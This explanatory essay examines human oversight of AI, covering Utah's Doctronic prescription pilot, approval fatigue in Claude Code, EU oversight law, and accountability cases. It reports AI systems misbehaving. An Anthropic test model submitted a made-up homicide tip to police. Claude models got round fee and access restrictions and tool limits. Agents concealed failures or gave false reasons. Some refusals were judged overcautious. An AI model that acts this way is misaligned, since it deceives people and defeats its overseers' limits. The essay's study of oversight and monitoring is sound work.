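Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce some of these rules against Doctronic for 12 months. The AI may renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. In its proposal, Doctronic said that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. It also noted that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the human check it wants to replace may not be very thorough.

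*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor.

The state planned to remove the doctor's approval in stages. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review them afterwards. Healthesystems says they will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample. In phase three, Doctronic will check random cases.

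The service opened in January 2026. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that phase two would begin only after consistent safety in phase one. The state later made that condition stricter, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic could originally move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

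In July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon, but seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every one, Fierce Healthcare reported. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents about three months in. Because doctors were approving the renewals, this is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

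Fierce Healthcare reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The second doctors found about two thirds of these requests for information unnecessary, which brought the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. If the second doctors were right, those requests delayed renewals for nothing, which supports Doctronic's complaint about the burden of checks.

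These results call for caution because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. The state has begun an independent review. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might lower the 97% rate. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

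Alan Smith, the chair of the medical board, speaking for himself, gave Perrone an example of a rare error that could be very harmful. The list of drugs includes blood thinners, which can be dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

A few such errors can reverse the result in the table. Suppose again that 2% of outputs are wrong, but one error in twenty costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, while a false correction still costs $1,000. If the checker catches 60% of both kinds of error, the check gains about $32 instead of losing $27.60. If the checker catches 60% of the $1,000 errors but none of the $100,000 ones, the check loses about $28. A human check is worth keeping here only if it catches the expensive errors. A doctor in Utah who sees only the chatbot's notes won't know about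 an ulcer that the chatbot failed to ask about, unless the doctor asks for more information.

Even 250 prescriptions per group of drugs are too few to reveal rare errors reliably. If one renewal in a thousand led to serious harm, a sample of 250 would still have a 78% chance of including no such case. After 250 renewals without serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The later reviews could find some of these errors, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

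The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, even when the physician approves it only through a protocol set for the AI. The agreement suspends some professional discipline for doctors whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, although patients keep their right to sue.

Doctronic's original term was due to end in October 2026, and the office said any extension would need a new decision. That month the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Some of Utah's pilots go beyond prescription renewals. One lets an AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. The pilot can move to weekly reviews after the fact only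 if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a condition that should have stopped it.

### What it could mean for jobs

Luu expects companies to lay off people who only pass on AI output once models are good enough. If checking that output also stops being worthwhile, people who add value by checking it could lose their jobs too. According to Perrone, Oskowitz imagines handing Doctronic's AI many routine medical tasks, such as ordering tests and analysing the results, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients. Where doctors are scarce, as they are in at least part of most Utah counties, this might shorten waits without any doctor losing a job. Elsewhere, health systems might employ fewer doctors.

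Adam Meier works on health policy at the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Many state bills to license medical AI follow its template. He told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, and Doctronic has an interest in taking it over. But renewing a blood thinner for someone with a new stomach ulcer is just as dangerous whatever Smith's motives for pointing it out.

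## The argument for keeping human oversight and making it work

Smith fears that an AI renewing blood thinners will fail to ask about a new stomach ulcer. People who want to keep human oversight see similar risks wherever AI systems act, because a system can fail in ways its makers didn't foresee and some of what it does can't be undone. They want someone who can notice a failure and stop the system, even if most checks find nothing.

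*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that someone has to judge an AI agent's actions while it is working. An agent is useful because it works out its own steps, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Testing long sequences of actions thoroughly also costs more than most companies can afford. By the time the agent finishes, it may have deleted files, leaked private data or made an unauthorised payment.

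In the formula for V, an action that can't be undone has a very large L. If one action in 10,000 destroys records worth $1 million, a checker who catches half of these errors saves an average of $50 per action, before the cost of checking. A checker who catches 2% saves $2. The argument for oversight therefore depends on d, the share of errors that the checker catches. Some of the strongest supporters of oversight are also the harshest critics of the checks that companies use now.

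### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the test's designers hadn't anticipated. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, posing as a possible witness, and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

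To prevent accidents, the instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything that could do damage. But Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and no investigator had seen it. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests.

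The incident is good evidence that rules written in advance miss cases, but weaker evidence that a person should approve every action. Anyone asked to approve a false witness statement would probably have refused, but a test that works through random web pages may produce far more requests than anyone could read carefully. Checking a sample of submitted forms each week would have taken much less work and might have found the tip in July.

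The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

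Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. A model that followed such a ranking would tell its user that the data required a fee and leave the decision to them. That would make an overseer's job much easier, because the model would stop when a person needs to decide. The ranking would help less with the police tip, because the model faced no restriction in that case.

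### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or intervene.

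The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether a real person can do it at each decision. An employer could give its recruiters an override button and a training course on automation bias, but also require them to approve 300 applications in a morning, which is too many to review properly.

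Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a person. If a lender's model rejects loan applications and the rejections go straight to the applicants, Article 22 covers those decisions. The lender could instead have an employee click "confirm" on 600 rejections in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. It could then argue that Article 22 no longer applied because a person had made every decision, though the applicants would be no better off.

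In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think most AI systems will probably fall outside the rule, so the public will know little about how they work. They go too far in suggesting that people affected by these systems' decisions have no GDPR protection, because the rest of the regulation still applies, including the right to see the personal data a company holds about them. But they identify the same incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm that the Commission has since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say their systems had a "human in the loop" and disclose nothing more.

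Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, insists that "human input needs to be meaningful" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). Its guidance expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. The lender's employee with 48 seconds would probably fail this test, so the decision would count as solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice also narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

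These tests make it harder for a lender to rely on a nominal reviewer, but an applicant still has to find out that the reviewer was nominal. A rejection letter with an employee's name on it looks the same whether the employee spent 48 seconds or half an hour on the file.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he wrote that such rules rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. If people can't, the rules "legitimize" flawed algorithms, because an agency can adopt one and point to a human reviewer as the safeguard.

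Suppose a benefits agency is considering software that flags claims as fraudulent, and 20% of its flags are wrong. The agency might reject the software if it had to use it without human reviewers, but with them it can tell the public that a person examines every flag. If the reviewers catch a third of the wrong flags, the ones they miss are still about 13% of all flags, and the agency has accused people whom it might otherwise have left alone.

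The reviewers have a positive V in this example, because the software would do more damage without them. But V compares checked output with the same output unchecked, whereas Green compares using the software with reviewers to not adopting it at all. A check can therefore improve every batch of decisions and still leave the public worse off, if the agency would never have bought the software without the check. The reviewers may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

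Green's conclusion depends on what the agency would otherwise do. Requiring reviewers helps if the agency would have bought the software without them and let it run unchecked, which Green doesn't advocate. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm. Under that rule, the benefits agency would have had to find out before adopting the software that its reviewers catch only a third of the wrong flags.

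Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to advertising and academic writing. Their word "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that uses the presence of a human to make an AI system look safe. They argue that the word "loop" is misleading. A person who steers a robot remotely is in a real loop, because they receive information from its sensors and send instructions back to its motors. A loan decision has no such return path, because the reviewer doesn't routinely find out whether it was right.

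The choice of metaphor matters less than they suggest, because a reviewer with a misleading job title can still catch errors. The lack of feedback matters more, because a reviewer who never learns which decisions were wrong has little chance to improve.

They also suggest questions to ask whenever someone mentions a human in the loop. Does the person help train the system or help make decisions? What effect does the person supposedly have, and is there any evidence for it? If the person takes part in decisions with no evident effect, Wilson and colleagues think the phrase is probably humanwashing. Doctronic's pilot in Utah does fairly well by this test, because the company has disclosed how often its doctors wanted more information. Many companies publish no such data, so outsiders can't tell whether their reviewers are useless or have a useful effect that nobody has measured.

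### How overseeing an agent wears down the overseer

Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms well. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing algorithms makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when the system needs help, which is only when something unusual has happened.

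Agents are hard to supervise partly because they produce material faster than anyone can read it. Say the engineer whose invoicing service keeps crashing asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads logs, writes a plan, edits files, runs tests and changes the plan. To supervise it properly, the engineer would have to follow its written reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and the results. The engineer also wants the crashes to stop, and so has to get the work done and question it at the same time. Even reading everything might not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons for their actions that weren't the real ones.

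Many agents ask permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers.

That rate proves little alone, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic's article also describes a more informative experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

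The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own automated check, which did far better than the testers on the same commands. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally artificial throughout. Fatigue may not explain all of it, though, because testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests and so be overrepresented in the later results.

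As the catch rate falls, fewer actions are worth checking. If each request takes ten seconds to read and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a checker who blocks 17% of dangerous commands is worthwhile when such a command would cause more than about 16 hours of lost work. If the checker blocks only 5%, the threshold rises to about 56 hours. Deleting a company's main database could easily lose that much work, but most mistakes in a programmer's own files wouldn't.

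Many users have already decided that permission requests aren't worth reading. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without a request. In a quarter of interactive sessions, the user had bypassed the requests from the beginning.

People who approve without reading also lose track of what the agent is doing. Psychologists call perceiving and understanding the state of what one is supervising "situation awareness". When the agent asks the engineer to approve a database restart at its fortieth step, the right answer may depend on a file it changed at the twelfth. An engineer who wrote the fix would remember that change, but one who only approved it may not. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would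 follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The last part of the argument is that training could make oversight harder. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could teach the model to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would be harder to oversee, so the next round of approvals would be even worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it is the most speculative part of their case. It is plausible because people tend to prefer models that agree with them, but approval fatigue is a concern even if the loop doesn't occur.

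### Whether skill fades

One claim is that people who rely on AI lose the skills they need to oversee it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel. The tool highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after the introduction.

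This fits Bainbridge's prediction, but the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. The study also measured how well doctors work alone, whereas an overseer usually has the AI's help. The lost skill matters when the tool is unavailable or misses a growth the doctor would once have seen.

Programmers may fail to acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored lower. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what happens over months or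 years.

A company that relies on checkers might not notice either effect for some time, because its senior engineers learned to find faults before AI could do it for them and may keep much of that ability. Their replacements will have learned with the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues worry that such people may never develop the skills that oversight requires, and that eventually nobody in an organisation will understand the work well enough to supervise it.

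They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. This study is much weaker support because it doesn't measure whether those people can spot an error.

Perhaps people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise an action that is one step in a plan they have to keep in mind. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. The first reply is stronger, because people coped when search engines changed quickly too. Adapting may not help, though, if people adapt to permission requests by turning them off.

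### Designing a check that a person can do

If too many requests cause approval fatigue, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest specifying what an agent may do without asking, letting software check anything that needs no judgement, and grouping related changes for a person to review together. Reviewing 100 requests for ten seconds each takes an engineer about 17 minutes. If only ten of those actions are hard to reverse, the engineer could review just those ten for 100 seconds each in the same time.

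Claude Code's users seem to think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is only suggestive, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command. Sending fewer requests also works only if someone correctly decides beforehand which actions need approval. In the Philadelphia test, whoever wrote the instructions left form submissions off the list of forbidden actions.

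Anthropic's auto mode moves much of the screening to another AI system, which examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for permission each time. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

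Someone who wants to remove human checks could cite auto mode as a replacement, but in the case of the report it also brought a person one decision that mattered, as defenders of oversight ask. That person may still decide badly, especially if weeks have passed since the last request.

Other remedies are meant to make people think before they approve. A system might prompt reviewers to say what evidence would change their minds, or require them to verify a consequential action before the agent proceeds. In a stricter version, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

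Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested some of these designs in an experiment published in 2021. They compared ordinary AI advice, accompanied by explanations, with versions that made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These versions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped most, which gives companies that sell AI tools a reason not to offer them.

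Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's output brings back the problem that Relins and Birks raised about case summaries, because a police analyst would have to read the whole file before seeing the AI's summary.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) tries to avoid that drawback by dividing the work differently. Her tool is for people who compare AI systems by grading their answers. In her example, the systems have written about avocado farming in Mexico. An expert reads some answers, with the systems' names hidden, highlights a passage about criminal gangs and notes why it matters. An LLM turns the note into a precise question and searches all the other answers for a response to it. The expert labels the point as something a good answer must have, should have or should avoid, and can reword the question after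 seeing what it matches.

The LLM isn't allowed to add points of its own, so the expert never has to accept or reject its opinion of what matters. This approach suits tasks where one standard applies to many outputs. It would be little help to the engineer, who has one invoicing service and one agent to supervise. Dietz presents a prototype and doesn't report testing whether it helps experts judge better.

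An organisation can also measure d directly, if roughly, by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Planted errors are also errors that somebody thought of, so a good score is weaker evidence that the reviewer will catch the unforeseen failures that make oversight important. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or more training. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

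Their other proposals concern how organisations arrange the work. Overseers would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Nobody would approve output that they stand to benefit from, and managers would drop targets that reward people for approving a lot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and tests none of its remedies. It recommends combining them because each addresses a different weakness. Breaks can reduce tiredness, for example, but they don't remove the incentive to approve too much that a quota creates.

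Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better training will make AI systems reliable enough to need no overseer. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs could ever be free of failures. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a person is the best safeguard against the remaining failures. Anthropic's results suggest that a person isn't the best safeguard for some dangerous commands.

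Employers will probably find practice without AI the hardest remedy to accept, because it gives up some of the time that AI saves, though the loss in output may be smaller than it sounds. If AI doubles an engineer's output, working without it one day in ten lowers that output by 5%, from 20 days' worth of unaided work to 19 over ten days. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the programming experiment was designed to test whether one day in ten is enough to keep the skill.

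## The argument that a person must answer for the output

Some people want a person between an AI system and those who rely on it, even if that person never catches an error. They argue that someone has to answer for the output, so that others have a person to question, sue, discipline or trust. On this view, an engineer who approves an AI-written billing schedule contributes something just by putting their name to it, and the formula for V leaves that contribution out.

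Supporters often quote an IBM training slide, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Willison (2025) looked into the slide's origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. Someone found it among their father's work papers, and a picture of it appeared on Twitter in 2017. The person who posted the picture dated the slide to 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched several times and couldn't find a copy, so the date depends on the poster's word, but branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

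The slide's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. But a company can let a computer decide and take responsibility for the decision, even if nobody can hold the computer accountable.

### Four things a customer might want

Suppose the new schedule sends every customer two invoices. One customer wants to know why. Another paid both, went overdrawn and wants compensation. A third thinks somebody was careless and should be punished, and everyone wants the company to make sure it doesn't happen again. People use "accountable" to mean any of four things: explaining a decision, paying for harm, being punished and being corrected. Much of the argument over the slide comes from people using the word in different senses.

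The blogger Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks the slide is basically wrong. He takes it to mean that nobody can socially punish a computer, and he agrees. But he sees punishment as only a way to improve behaviour, and a clumsy one, since many people still behave terribly after being punished. He thinks it works better to watch closely and change whatever causes the mistakes, which we do far more thoroughly with software than we ever would with a person.

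To make the point, Masley imagines companies treating people the way they treat chatbots. In one example, an employee named Martha keeps getting a topic wrong, so her employer surgically rewires the faulty part of her brain. In another, a company discovers that a few of its 20 million representatives gave customers terrible advice, so it kills all 20 million and hires better ones. Doing this to people would be monstrous, but nobody objects when a company does something similar by replacing a chatbot with an improved version.

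Masley's main real example is a self-driving Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo car has the company's name on the side, so people know whom to complain to, and bad publicity gives the company a strong reason to improve its cars. Masley adds that companies shouldn't use computers to dodge accountability.

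His argument is strongest when the aim is to correct errors. If an AI agent double-bills a customer, the company can search its records for every similar case and change the instructions for all its agents overnight, which is much faster than retraining 500 clerks. But "neurosurgery" makes the methods sound too precise. Developers usually can't find and rewrite the part of an LLM that caused an error, so they change its instructions or train it further, then test whether the error has gone. Someone also has to check the records. Anthropic, for example, was slow to discover its model's false tip to the police.

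The Waymo example also depends on people. Those who complain about the cat complain to a company, whose managers decide whether to change the car. Masley shows that this can work without anyone behind the wheel, but somebody still has to receive the complaint and act on it.

### Who can explain, and who can pay

A reader commenting under Masley's post argues that a driver who hits a cat can explain afterwards what led to it. The driver's memory may be partly reconstructed, but it comes from thoughts the driver really had, whereas an AI would produce a plausible story unconnected to its actual computation. The research on agents' stated reasons that Mitchell and colleagues cite is consistent with this view.

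"No connection" is probably too strong, and people aren't very reliable at explaining their own choices either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about its quality. Still, an investigator can question a person at length and compare the answers with what the person wrote and did at the time.

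Someone who only passes on a model's output can explain it only by going back to ask the model, which makes them a worse source of explanations than either the shopper or the model itself. The need for explanations is therefore a reason to have someone who worked through the decision, but not a reason to have someone who only signs off on it.

Compensation requires someone with money, which software doesn't have. But the person in the loop usually can't pay for much either, and the victim may be able to get compensation without them. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) recounts how the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered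 Air Canada to pay the customer, even though no employee had written or approved the chatbot's answer.

Stanger, a political scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, want to make this the general rule. Companies that build or deploy an automated system would be liable for its output "unless a human adopts the output as their own". They object to companies that claim free-speech protection for a chatbot's words and then blame the machine or the user when those words cause harm. A Munich court took a similar view in May 2026, when it provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI-written summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. Google had argued that readers should not trust such a summary without checking it.

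This rule works well for the double invoices. The company that sent them compensates its customers, and whether it can recover anything from the model's maker is a matter between the two companies. Stanger and Schneier's formula doesn't settle how they should divide the loss.

The exception is harder to apply. It makes sense for a columnist who publishes a chatbot's paragraph under her own name. But an employer could have a clerk "adopt" 600 AI decisions a day and argue that the clerk now answers for them. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so a victim might still be compensated, but the clerk might still be fired. A law with this exception would need to define what counts as adoption, and a click shouldn't be enough.

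Punishment is the hardest of the four to get without a person. Kyle Kingsbury, the engineer who expects companies to employ "meat shields", points out in *The Future of Everything Is Lies, I Guess* that a court can fine a company that uses LLMs, but "only humans can apologize or go to jail". Masley could reply that this matters only if it improves behaviour. Even then, the person worth threatening with punishment is whoever can change the system. If a lawyer files cases that a chatbot invented, that person is the lawyer, and courts do penalise lawyers for this. If a clerk must make 600 decisions a day, it is the manager who set that number.

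### The worker who takes the blame

Some critics look at the same arrangement from the worker's side. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for a failure the operator had limited power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

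One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

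Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that accounts of it overlook the managers and designers. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information. A presidential commission described these wider problems, but still stated early in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

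Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case is less clear than Three Mile Island, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. But they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and attention fades when a person watches a car that nearly always drives itself.

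Kingsbury expects AI to create more such jobs. Some meat shields will answer only to their employer, like the people Meta hires to review its automated moderation decisions, while others will answer to a court. A company may also find it convenient to have subcontractors it can blame when the whole system goes wrong.

Kingsbury's example of a subcontractor is Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement whose reading list included books that didn't exist. The newspaper had bought the supplement from King Features, owned by Hearst, and King Features had given all 64 pages to Buscaglia, who used a chatbot. Buscaglia apologised, and so did the head of the newspaper's parent company. Kingsbury asks who the editors and managers in between were, and why they didn't apologise too.

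The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, uses the same case to explain his term "reverse centaur". A centaur is a person who uses a machine as an assistant. Doctorow was one when he ran 30 hours of podcasts through a transcription program to find a quotation, then listened to the passage to check it. A reverse centaur is a person who serves as the machine's assistant, at a pace the machine sets. Jason Koebler, a journalist who covered the story, had once compiled similar lists as an intern in a team of three, under an experienced journalist and backed by fact-checkers. Buscaglia worked on nearly the whole supplement alone. Doctorow concludes that Buscaglia's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

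This is partly fair. Buscaglia could have checked in well under an hour whether the books on the reading list existed, so he had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Checking every claim in 64 pages would have taken much longer, and the companies that bought those pages from one freelancer had reason to suspect that nobody was doing it. Doctorow admits that he doesn't know whether anyone told Buscaglia to use AI. One can blame Buscaglia for the list and also blame the companies for the arrangement.

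Joe Greathead, a software developer, describes a milder version in *Scapegoat in the loop*. Programmers use linters, programs that find and sometimes correct small faults in code. If a linter's change introduces a bug, Greathead's colleagues blame the linter and report the problem to its makers. If an AI's change introduces the same bug, they blame him, because everyone knows AI makes mistakes and he should have checked. He would fix the bug either way, but only the AI's bug would hurt his reputation.

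One reason for the difference is that a programmer who uses a tool known to be unreliable should check its work more carefully. Warning programmers that a model makes mistakes gives them a reason to check its work, but it doesn't give them time to do so. If an employer counts on AI to double the amount of code each person delivers, each person also has twice as much code to check.

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler sees the reverse centaur as a stage on the way to full automation. In his account, delivery drivers first help a mostly automated car, and later a robot does the whole job. If he is right, there will eventually be no driver to blame. That might be better for the public, because the company would have to answer for the car itself, as Waymo does.

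### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, an American health insurer, had doctors relay a computer's output long before chatbots. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system Cigna had introduced more than a decade earlier. PxDx doesn't use an LLM. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and flags claims that don't match. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds, but Cigna's doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

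Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to internal documents. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over the same two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors.

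One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had bone pain, and his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. Cheryl Dopke, one of Cigna's medical directors, signed a letter telling him that the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled them seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

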